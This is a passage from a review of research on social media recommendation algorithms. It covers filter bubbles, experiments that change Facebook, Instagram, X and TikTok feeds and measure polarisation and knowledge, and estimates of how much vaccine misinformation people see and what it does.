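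The method can't show where the viewers' tastes came from. Someone whose 2022 history is full of far-right videos may have found the first one through a recommendation years earlier. YouTube also changed its algorithm substantially in 2019, so the study doesn't test earlier stories about radicalisation.

### Newer audits of X, TikTok and YouTube

Audits since 2025 rely more on artificial users, and some use language models to decide what each account does. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 such accounts on X for 24 days after the November 2024 election. Each account had one of 14 personas based on census and political survey data, and read both X's personalised "For You" feed and its "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order.

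The personalised feed contained more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts than the time-ordered one. It amplified right-leaning posts for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts alike. Unlike a filter bubble, this skew shifts everybody's feed in the same direction. But right-leaning accounts also saw fewer left-leaning posts than they did in the time-ordered feed, which does separate the two groups. Changing only the age, gender or location on an account had no consistent effect overall.

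Ibrahim, Jang and Aldahoul (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, found a rightward skew in 323 experiments covering about 394,000 videos, mainly from videos attacking the opposing party. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026 and found that those interested in American politics drifted towards left-leaning videos. They suggest that events in the country may be the reason. The presidency had changed parties between the two studies, so a platform that favours attacks on whoever is in power would fit both results, though two audits are too few to establish that.

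Pecher and colleagues also tested three topics that matter more for trust in science: vaccines, climate change and the flat earth. The accounts watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched their assigned view and skipped the rest. TikTok responded much more strongly to interest in cooking, the neutral comparison, than to interest in any of the three. Accounts interested in vaccines or climate change drifted towards neutral videos. However, the videos that accounts still received on contested topics tended to agree with their assigned view. An opponent of vaccines might therefore see few videos about vaccines, but those few would tend to oppose them.

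The feed an artificial user gets depends on how it behaves. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers created 25 accounts and found that watching partisan videos did not politically personalise their feeds. The accounts had to search for political channels. According to earlier work cited in the paper, TikTok typically uses 30% to 50% of a feed to reinforce known interests and fills the rest with new material.

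YouTube's short-video recommendations move away from politics even faster. The audit in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) started from videos about the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's election. After the first recommendation, the videos became much less relevant to these topics and shifted towards entertainment. Watching each video for longer did not prevent this.

### Less news for everyone

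Those results point to a different worry, that feeds give people less news of any kind. The best evidence comes from Facebook. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) covers 5.2 million posts that 40 American news organisations published between January 2016 and February 2025, which drew nearly 7.9 billion reactions. After Meta decided to show less news and politics, reactions to the organisations' posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024.

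The algorithm is a more likely cause of the fall in reactions than a loss of interest in news or in Facebook. The news organisations did not post less, Facebook did not lose users, and Americans' overall news reading did not decline. Reactions to 21 non-news pages, including those of Walmart and the National Football League, rose by 78% over the same years. Low-quality news lost the most, and it also gained the most when Meta reversed the policy in early 2025.

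When feeds show less news, people lose shared facts but don't get separate ones in their place. If Ann and Ben both see football and recipes, neither learns from the feed that a new trial has found the vaccine safe. Ben may read about it in a newspaper. If Ann doesn't hear about it elsewhere, she keeps her earlier belief, and her feed has neither misled nor corrected her. Both feeds are epistemic bubbles in Nguyen's terms, since each lacks relevant voices. Talaga and colleagues did not study science pages, so posts by universities or health agencies may not have fallen by the same amount.

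Flaxman and colleagues found that even in 2013, only about 1 in 300 clicks on links posted on Facebook led to a substantive news article. When news is a small part of a feed, personalising it changes little of what most people see, which limits the harm a filter bubble can do. A minority who seek out political or medical content may still have very different feeds from everyone else.

### Whether the mass-media age had common ground

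People who argue that feeds destroyed shared truth assume that it once existed. Researchers can use Gentzkow and Shapiro's isolation index to compare the internet with older media and with face-to-face contact.

| Setting | Isolation index |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Magazines | 2.9 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 |
| Local newspapers | 4.1 |
| Online news | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
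| People at work | 16.8 |
| Neighbours | 18.7 |
| Family | 24.3 |
| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

The top row supports Sunstein's view that the evening news showed the same stories to citizens of all political leanings. The other rows fit less well with the idea that a common world has been lost. National newspapers divided their readers more than the internet did, and people were most separated among family and friends, whom they would be most likely to believe. The figures for personal contacts come from a survey in which people reported how many strong liberals and strong conservatives they knew, so they are only roughly comparable with the media figures.

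The data date from 2004 to 2009, after cable television and talk radio had split the audience but before personalised feeds dominated. They don't cover the 1960s, when there were far fewer channels and people presumably saw more of the same things. They do show that Americans' social lives were politically divided before feeds could have caused it. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) makes a similar point with voter records for 180 million Americans. Twitter users do tend to form politically uniform networks, but partisans also live near others of their own party, which accounts that blame social media usually leave out.

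People who watched the same programme did not necessarily trust it, either. Jamieson and Cappella described Limbaugh's audience in 2008, and conservatives' confidence in science had been falling since the 1970s. A shared source can also be wrong, and if three evening newscasts all repeated the same mistaken report, viewers across the country would have shared a false belief.

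## What happens to beliefs when the feed is changed

Researchers test whether a different feed would change people's minds by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users, because records of what people see can't show this. Most of the large experiments took place in the United States around an election and measured political attitudes. Many measured affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other political side rather than disagreement about policy. The usual tool is a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each side's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own side 75 and the other side 25 has a gap of 50 degrees.

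### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta gave academics access to its data on the 2020 election and let them run experiments. The experiments changed the feeds of consenting users for about three months, starting in late September. The academics had the final say over the analysis and took no pay from Meta, which could not block publication.

Andrew Guess of Princeton University and his colleagues ran two of these experiments. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), they replaced the algorithmic feed with one that put the newest posts first. People then spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs, reported that these users showed no significant change in affective polarisation, disagreement over issues, political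 knowledge or other key attitudes.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports an experiment that removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds. Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on less partisan news. Their opinions did not detectably change, but they knew less about current events than the control group, evidently because the missing reshares had included real reporting as well as unreliable news.

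Nyhan and colleagues tested the echo-chamber worry more directly, with 23,377 Facebook users. In the treated group's feeds, Facebook gave a lower ranking to everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Like-minded sources made up 36.2% of this group's feed, compared with 53.7% of the control group's. Sources with no clear leaning replaced more of the like-minded content than opposing sources did. Treated users also became more likely to click on or react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

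After the election, the researchers compared the groups on eight measures, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and found no measurable difference on any of them. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. They also made 272 estimates of effects within particular groups, such as people with strong views or little political knowledge, and none was statistically significant.

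The change in political content was small, however. On a typical day, treated users saw 92 posts from like-minded sources instead of 143. Only about 7% of what people saw on Facebook was political, so the experiment cut like-minded political posts from about ten a day to about six. Treated users could still get political views from television and family, and the experiment took place during a presidential campaign.

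In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and paid a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to deactivate for one week, so that everyone experienced leaving. The effects on polarisation, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy were all close to zero.

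Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on people's overall factual knowledge either. Further analysis suggests that two opposite changes may have cancelled each other out. People who left knew less general news, but they may also have believed less of the misinformation circulating online.

The volunteers were unusual, since 52,821 of the 10.6 million Facebook users Meta invited agreed to take part and were willing to leave. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who would refuse to give up Facebook for $150, and Facebook may influence these people most.

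*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports an experiment in which people left Facebook during France's 2022 presidential election. They felt slightly better and knew less news, as in earlier studies. A 2018 American experiment by Allcott and colleagues did find lower political polarisation among people who left for a month. But its polarisation index included a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party, which leaving Facebook directly affects. Measured dislike of the other side did not change significantly.

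### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The feed changes in 2020 all took something away from people who had been using Facebook or Instagram, often for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching between feeds in both directions, without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid each of them to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. 4,965 people finished.

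Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced four groups, and the table shows their answers at the end of the experiment.

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing Republican policy priorities (average score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
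| Finding the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on raised the score for Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 points. It also raised the share of people who found the Trump investigations unacceptable by 5.5 points and hostility to Ukraine's president by 7.4 points. Across all the questions on policy and current events, answers shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

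These estimates are imprecise because only 1,206 people began on the chronological feed. The first two effects could plausibly be as small as 1 point or as large as 9 or 10. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats hardly moved. Party allegiance and affective polarisation did not change for anyone.

The last two columns show that switching the algorithm off had almost no effect. A shortage of participants can't explain this, because three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one.

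Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed did. People who had newly switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feed.

Suppose Ann uses the chronological feed and follows 50 accounts, which all post equally often. Four belong to activists, so activists write 8% of the posts in her feed. She switches to the algorithmic feed, which introduces her to four more activists, and she follows them. If she then returns to the chronological feed, activists will write 15% of its posts, because 8 of the 54 accounts she follows now belong to activists. Ben has used the algorithm for years and followed his four extra activists long ago. When researchers switch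 his algorithm off, activists' share of his feed stays at 15%. The researchers find no effect, even though the algorithm had nearly doubled that share before the study began.

The data fit this explanation fairly well. In a small subsample, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on had raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds by 9 percentage points. In the table, people who switched to the algorithm ended up close to those who had used it all along, as we would expect if the algorithm causes a lasting shift.

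But people who had chosen the chronological feed were also older and better educated than the other users, and more of them used X for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but the researchers can't rule out differences they did not measure. For example, a stronger desire for control might make people both choose the chronological feed and react differently to the algorithm.

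If Gauthier and colleagues are right, the 2020 results show less than many people thought. Nearly everyone in those experiments was in Ben's position. Their attitudes did not change, which shows that three months with a different feed does not undo any effect the earlier years had, but leaves open whether there was one. This objection applies less to the deactivation study, because people who leave a platform also stop seeing every account they follow there, and their attitudes barely changed either.

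The result from X also can't simply be applied to Facebook, because X's algorithm in 2023 favoured conservative posts, while Facebook's in 2020 showed people less politics than a chronological feed would have. Nobody has published an experiment that turns on Facebook's ranking for people who weren't already using it.

### Changing which posts come first

Switching a whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once, but an experiment that Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published in 2025 changed only the position of certain posts. They used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. Moving these posts down for ten days made people about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on the same kind of measure, probably because X's two feeds differ in many ways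 and both contain plenty of hostile posts.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such effects appear over a longer period and on more than one platform. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms and chose three of the entries, then added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension altered what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Each person kept either the platforms' normal ranking or one of these five:

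- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced some political posts with surprising ones, for example a liberal source taking a typically conservative position.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties. A language model scored each post from 1 to 5 for an average Republican and an average Democrat, and a post needed at least 3 from both. One that scored 5 and 2 was out.
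- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings, matched to topics the user liked.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on the thermometer. That would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 51st. Stray and colleagues point out that the American gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. The two rankings with the largest effects, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (0.042) and "Add News" (0.044), were the only ones that were statistically significant on their own.

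An effect this small could be due to chance. The experiment had ten primary outcomes, and even if none of them had really changed, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. But the effect went in the same direction under all five rankings, and its size is similar to what others have found. For example, when the economist Ro'ee Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side, the gap narrowed by about 1 degree.

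None of the rankings improved people's knowledge of the news, not even Add News, which could fill up to 15% of a feed with news. In the test, people saw five recent headlines, two of them altered to be false, and had to identify which events had happened. Five headlines measure knowledge only roughly, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will end up with the same facts if a feed delivers the same accurate reports to everyone.

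People who saw the new rankings spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, and they reported somewhat worse experiences overall. Those with the Add News or Challenging Stereotypes rankings were the least satisfied.

Two other research groups used imitation platforms, which give them full control over what people see. One is the team behind the small feed experiment that the University of Copenhagen described. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* adds that participants often found posts approved by their own side interesting, insightful and of high quality, although feeds of these posts had left them with the least accurate beliefs. So asking users whether a post was worth their time would not necessarily reveal that the platform had misled them.

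The same team tried two alternatives. "Bridging-based" ranking favours posts that different groups approve of, and it partly succeeded in bringing people's beliefs closer together. "Intelligence-based" ranking favours posts that are likely to move people's beliefs towards the right answer. It improved accuracy in some cases, mainly on questions with an objective answer. Many scientific questions have one, but to rank posts this way a company would need to know the answer, or at least which posts lead people towards it. Neither method did best on every topic.

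The other group, Liu and colleagues, studied video recommendations and published their result in 2025 as *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Stray and colleagues caution that experiments on imitation platforms may not carry over to real ones. People know they are taking part in a study, and an evening of recommended videos is far less exposure than years on YouTube.

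### Following video creators

The accounts people follow may matter more than the order of their posts, so one useful experiment is to change whom they follow. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 between August and December 2024. They recommended five creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube to each person outside two comparison groups. One comparison group got nothing, and the other got only emails and text messages about policy issues. Of the people given recommendations, some got progressive creators who mostly made political videos, others got progressive creators who mostly covered subjects such as food or fashion and occasionally mentioned a political issue, and a third group got creators who avoided politics.

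Recommendations alone only modestly changed what people watched, so the main results come from people whom the researchers also paid to take quizzes about the creators every two weeks. These people watched 11 to 15 videos from each creator. Compared with people who followed non-political creators, those who followed either kind of progressive creator moved about 0.1 standard deviations to the left on policy around the time of the election. In January they were still about 10 percentage points more likely to give money to liberal rather than conservative causes.

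People who followed the non-political creators became more conservative. The researchers' best guess is that the quizzes led them to spend more time on social media overall, at a time when right-leaning content was doing well. If so, spending more time on a platform can shift people's opinions even if they don't choose to follow anyone political.

The creators who seldom discussed politics earned more trust from their viewers, and each of their political videos was probably more persuasive. Persuasion was strongest among viewers who felt connected to their creators. The experiment did not expose anyone to attacks on scientists, but it shows that people can come to trust strangers on video within a few months and then adopt some of their opinions.

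However, Chmel and colleagues cite a month-long experiment with college students that found no change in attitudes. The quizzes also make the size of the effect hard to interpret. Paying people to remember videos may have made them more attentive than normal viewers, but people who follow a creator by choice may trust that creator more.

### What the designs leave out

Experiments that change people's feeds compare groups in the same society, so they miss any effect that reaches both groups. Suppose feeds lower trust in scientists by 5 points, 1 from posts that users read themselves and 4 from friends, journalists and politicians who repeat what they saw online. Researchers who switch off some users' feeds would find an effect of only 1 point, because those users still talk to the same friends and hear the same politicians. People who have never used social media would also lose 4 points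 of trust, which an experiment on users would not measure.

Slow effects are also easy to miss. In the experiment on like-minded sources, the smallest change in affective polarisation that Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect was 0.019 standard deviations. A feed that raised polarisation by 0.015 every three months would be too small an influence for them to detect reliably, but it would add 0.6 over ten years if the effects kept adding up, which they may not. On X, new users of the algorithm matched long-standing ones within seven weeks, which looks more like a one-time change than a steady increase. Nyhan and colleagues also found no sign that their results depended on how long people had been on Facebook. These findings are not conclusive, because nobody has randomly assigned people to use a feed, or to do without one, for years.

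Ranking also changes what people write. If a platform rewards posts that get replies, some creators will learn to post whatever provokes replies, and a user who switches to a chronological feed will still see posts that creators wrote for the algorithm. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, partly because creators would adapt to it. Their extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. These expectations are reasonable, but nobody has tested them.

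The timing of the studies may have mattered too. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that opinions are especially hard to change during a bitter presidential campaign. The X experiment, which found changes, took place more than a year before an election. Opinions about a new vaccine that nobody has yet argued over might be even easier to change.

*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a drawback to each way of running experiments on platforms. Working with a company gives researchers access to the real ranking system, but companies rarely agree to this and choose their partners. Extensions don't need the company's permission, but they change only what a user sees on one device. Imitation platforms allow precise control but are less realistic.

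### Whether anyone measured trust in science

The table lists the main outcomes of these experiments, with the one in each that comes closest to science or truth.

| Experiment | Main outcomes | Closest to science or truth |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed, Facebook and Instagram | Polarisation, political knowledge | Political knowledge |
| No reshares, Facebook | Political opinions, news knowledge | News knowledge |
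| Fewer like-minded sources, Facebook | Polarisation, views of candidates and the election | Belief in false claims |
| Deactivation, Facebook and Instagram | Polarisation, knowledge, participation, votes | Belief in misinformation |
| Algorithm on or off, X | Policy priorities, views on current events, partisanship, wellbeing | None |
| Less partisan hostility, X | Affective polarisation | None |
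| Five new rankings, three platforms | Polarisation, empathy, news knowledge, wellbeing, time spent | Trust in people in general |
| Imitation feed | Consensus and accuracy of beliefs | Accuracy on questions with an objective answer |
| Video creators | Policy views, party preferences, knowledge, donations | Trust in the creators |

None of these experiments reports an effect on trust in scientists, or on whether people think truth differs from group to group. A few of the knowledge questions may have touched on science, and some of the creators whom Chmel and colleagues recommended had made videos about climate change or public health. But knowing a fact about a virus is different from trusting the scientists who discovered it. The closest result on trust is from Stray and colleagues, whose rankings raised people's trust in others by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

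Trust in scientists might change with the feed, as opinions on current events did on X, or stay the same, as party allegiance did. American survey data suggest some of each, since Republicans' confidence in scientists fell quickly during the pandemic and then barely moved for four years. Even if trust changed as much as those opinions did, the direct effect of X would be small. Suppose that switching on the algorithm cut trust in scientists by 5.5 points, the size of the shift on the Trump investigations. About 23% of Americans used Twitter, according to Nyhan and colleagues, so if all of them had switched from a chronological feed to the algorithm, national trust would have fallen by about 1.3 points. Republicans' confidence in scientists fell by 22 points. If feeds were the main cause, larger platforms or indirect effects would have to account for the rest.

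The best evidence on beliefs about health comes from an observational study. Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed Americans from December 2020 to June 2021. Each month they picked widely shared news stories about COVID-19, some true and some false, and asked people to judge a claim from each. They also tracked how long 1,010 of these people spent on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram. People scored about 0.75 on average, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means telling true from false perfectly.

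Time on any of the four platforms had no significant link with this score. People who said they used YouTube or Twitter more did very slightly better, but the tracking data did not confirm it. The researchers compared the same people from month to month, which removes the influence of fixed traits such as education. But they measured only time, so an hour a day of cooking videos counted the same as an hour a day of videos against vaccines. The result is evidence against broad damage to people's ability to recognise false health claims, but the score does not measure whether they trust scientists or think that the truth about vaccines is the same for everyone.

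Researchers could ask those questions in an experiment using existing methods. Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe how to build and test custom feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply the ranking. Researchers could randomly assign people to feeds with more or fewer posts attacking scientists, then ask them how competent and honest scientists are, and whether someone who holds the opposite view about a vaccine is mistaken. To account for the asymmetry on X, they would have to recruit people who were new to algorithmic feeds and keep surveying them after the experimental feed ended.

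## How much misinformation people see and what it does

Americans who spent more time on social media during the pandemic were no worse at telling true claims about COVID-19 from false ones. This finding does not show how many false claims people saw or whether seeing them changed what they did.

Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whether or not the person spreading them knows it. *Defining Misinformation and Related Terms in Health-Related Literature* defines disinformation as false information spread on purpose, and malinformation as accurate information used in the wrong context. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), misinformation researcher Jennifer Allen gave an example of a true but misleading story. The most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 American election was about military ballots found in the trash, mostly votes for Donald Trump. The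 headline left out that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

### How the definition changes the total

Researchers can't check every post, so they count misinformation in one of three ways. Some count only items that fact-checkers have rated false, which misses any misinformation the fact-checkers haven't checked. Some count everything from websites with a bad reputation, although these sites also publish accurate articles and reputable sites sometimes publish false ones. Others count anything that gives a misleading impression, which requires someone to judge what impression a headline gives.

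The table applies each rule to Facebook's records of links about COVID-19 vaccines to show how much the choice matters. Americans saw these links 2.7 billion times in the first three months of 2021. The figures come from MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) and CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*.

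| What counts | Views | Share of all views of vaccine links |
|---|---|---|
| Links that fact-checkers flagged | 8.7 million | 0.3% |
| Links from sites with low credibility | about 140 million | 5.1% |
| Unflagged stories implying that the vaccine was harmful | hundreds of millions | at least 7% |

The measured share of misinformation also depends on what researchers divide by. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) collects estimates that all rely on lists of untrustworthy sites.

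| What researchers measured | Share from untrustworthy sites |
|---|---|
| Political links that Twitter users saw, United States, 2016 | 6.7% |
| Visits to news sites, United States, around the 2016 election | 5.9% |
| All web traffic, four Western countries, 2017 to 2021 | 0.1% to 4.4% |
| Everything Americans read and watch, including television | 0.1% |

Misinformation can be a small share of everything a person sees but a large share of what they see on a particular topic. Someone who watches football for four hours and reads ten articles about vaccines, three of them false, sees little misinformation overall but still gets a poor picture of vaccines. But large absolute numbers can make a problem look bigger than it is. Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, according to the company, but their posts made up 0.004% of what Americans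 saw in their feeds.

Newer measurements also don't show how much of what people see is misinformation. In 2025 the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback searched six platforms in four European countries for posts on contested topics such as health and the war in Ukraine. It classed about 20% of the TikTok posts it collected as false or misleading, compared with about 2% on LinkedIn. These are shares of posts that matched the search terms, and most of what people see on TikTok is about other topics.

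Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, also found that the choice of search keywords can add more uncertainty to an estimate than random sampling error does. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 posts containing the word "vaccine" and judge 50 of them misleading, or 5%. If adding the phrase "jab injuries" brings in another 100 posts, 40 of them misleading, the estimate rises to 8%, though nothing on the platform has changed.

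### A small group sees and shares most of it

People also differ widely in how much misinformation they see, which an average doesn't show. In a 2019 study of the 2016 election, Nir Grinberg and colleagues matched Twitter accounts to American voter records and found that 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from untrustworthy sites. If 1,000 such users saw these links 1,000 times in total, or once each on average, ten people would account for 800 of those views and the other 990 for the remaining 200.

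Sharing was just as lopsided in 2020. Grinberg and two colleagues followed more than 660,000 registered voters on Twitter and found that 2,107 of them, about 0.3%, shared 80% of the links to fake news sites (summarised in Iyer, 2024, *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment*). Women, older people and Republicans were overrepresented among these "supersharers", who seem to have reposted by hand rather than with automated accounts. Roughly one in twenty of the voters followed at least one of them.

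*Tu crois que c'est vrai?* (Berriche, 2024), a doctoral thesis based on online records and interviews, also found that only a small group of users in France shared fake news. These users were no less educated than others, but they were more political and more critical of institutions. They were also so active online that they could push their side's favourite subjects into public debate.

People who follow accounts that spread health misinformation rarely turn to better sources when offered them. In *Follow Nudges without Budges*, Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025) showed advertisements on X to followers of five such accounts, inviting them to follow either the CDC or a team of scientists who explain health research. Users clicked on 1.04% of the 28,582 advertisements shown, and the scientists gained three followers. Most people ignore most advertisements, so this is only weak evidence that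 these followers are unusually closed to other sources.

Between 2016 and 2019, less than 1% of Americans accounted for 85% of the consumption of content casting doubt on vaccines. In 2021, by contrast, the most-viewed Facebook story casting doubt on the new Covid-19 vaccine came from a mainstream newspaper and reached more than a fifth of the platform's American users.

### The estimate for vaccine stories on Facebook

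That story is central to a 2024 study in *Science* by Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand. They reasoned that a story's impact depends on both how persuasive it is and how many people see it, so a mildly worrying story with a huge audience can do more harm than a shocking one that few people see. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes how they estimated these two factors.

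1. They showed 8,603 Americans either a neutral post or one of 40 vaccine posts that fact-checkers had debunked. One false post lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average, though some posts had much larger effects than others.
2. They repeated the test on 10,122 people with 90 vaccine articles that Facebook users had shared widely, most of which were not outright falsehoods.
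3. Another group rated the headlines for qualities such as surprise, plausibility and political slant. Only one quality consistently predicted a headline's effect, which was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harmed people's health. Once the researchers took this into account, it made no significant difference whether the headline was false.
4. They used such ratings and language software to predict the effect of all 13,206 popular vaccine links on Facebook.
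5. They combined each predicted effect with the number of times Facebook users had seen the link.

In simplified form, the last step is:

change in intentions per user = views × effect per view ÷ number of users

Facebook's roughly 233 million American users saw flagged links 8.7 million times, or about 0.037 times each. If each view lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 points, the average fall would be 0.056 points, close to the published estimate of 0.05. A mainstream *Chicago Tribune* article had a headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID vaccination and the CDC's investigation of the death. Users saw it 54.9 million times, or 0.24 times each. Even if it was only half as persuasive as a typical flagged falsehood, this headline would have lowered intentions by 0.18 points, about three times as much as all the flagged links together.

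The researchers estimated that unflagged stories casting doubt on the vaccine lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 2.28 percentage points per user, 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did. They calculated that roughly 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated without such content. A fall of 2.3 points among 233 million people would mean over 5 million fewer people intending to get vaccinated, so the lower figure presumably allows for people who intend to but never do.

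These totals are much less certain than the experiments behind them. Participants stated their intentions right after reading a headline the researchers showed them, whereas Facebook users scroll past headlines and may forget them within days. The calculation also extends results from 130 headlines to more than 13,000 and assumes that the effects of repeated views add up. On the other hand, the data cover only links, so the totals leave out any effect of the videos, photos and written posts that may have carried much of the misinformation.

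The comparison between the two kinds of story is more reliable, because most of these weaknesses affect both. Flagged falsehoods would have to be far more persuasive than they were in the experiments to close a 46-fold gap. But the gap doesn't show that fact-checking was unnecessary, because one reason so few people saw the links that fact-checkers flagged is that Facebook reduced their reach. Meta has since ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, so the share could be higher now.

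The 2.28 points also can't all be called damage from misinformation, because the researchers selected stories by whether they suggested that the vaccine was harmful, and an accurate report of a real side effect does that too. The *Tribune* article said that the cause of the doctor's death was uncertain, and the CDC really was investigating. The headline was misleading because it implied a cause and gave no idea how many vaccinated people would have died within two weeks anyway.

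The size of the article's audience matters as much as its effect for the argument about personalised feeds. More than 50 million people saw the same story from the same newspaper, the kind of shared experience that Sunstein feared the internet would remove. Feeds may have helped to spread it, since alarming headlines attract comments, but if so, they gave a large public the same misleading impression. The experiments did not test whether readers trusted scientists less afterwards.

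### The dispute over harm

Researchers who read the same evidence disagree about how worried people should be. In *Misinformation on Misinformation*, Altay, Berriche and Acerbi (2023) argue that people are more alarmed about online misinformation than the evidence justifies. They say the internet is full of memes and entertainment rather than misinformation or news, and that people who share a false story don't necessarily believe it. They also argue that surveys exaggerate how many people hold false beliefs, because many respondents lack information and guess, and that misinformation often reaches people who already agree with it.

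Budak and colleagues similarly argue that most people see little false or extreme content, that those who see a lot have usually looked for it, and that effects on attitudes fade too quickly to build up from occasional exposure. When the far-right site Parler went offline in 2021, its users' overall consumption of fringe content did not detectably fall, because they moved to similar sites. David Rothschild, one of Budak's co-authors, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people to go to YouTube for baking videos and end up on Nazi websites.

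Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) reply in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* that misinformation is not rare under a reasonably inclusive definition, and that it changes important beliefs and behaviour. In an earlier article, *Thinking clearly about misinformation* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2024), several of the same researchers explain that narrow counts miss so much because a false story can reach people who never visit the site that started it. A friend repeats the gist, a politician alludes to it, and a newspaper reports the controversy. By then the story may seem familiar, and people tend to judge familiar claims true.

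This dispute is partly about what counts as misinformation. The Facebook study, co-written by Watts, one of Budak's co-authors, fits both positions. Fabricated stories were a tiny share of what people saw, as Altay and Budak would expect, while misleading ones had a large estimated effect, as Ecker and Tay would expect. If the *Tribune* headline counts as misinformation, then misinformation is a serious problem for which professional journalism is largely responsible.

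The two sides also disagree about causes, which a shared definition wouldn't settle. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agree that misinformation shapes the form false beliefs take, such as the idea that vaccines cause autism, but deny that this means it causes people to refuse vaccines. In their account, people who already distrust institutions find such claims appealing and would probably refuse vaccines without them.

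Tay and colleagues answer that a symptom can also be a cause. They define a cause as something whose absence would change the outcome if all else were the same. If misinformation were only a symptom, removing it would leave just as many false beliefs, and they find that implausible. The belief that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, for example, would hardly have spread if the media had not publicised a fraudulent study. They add that causes can work together, as a fire needs both a lit match and oxygen.

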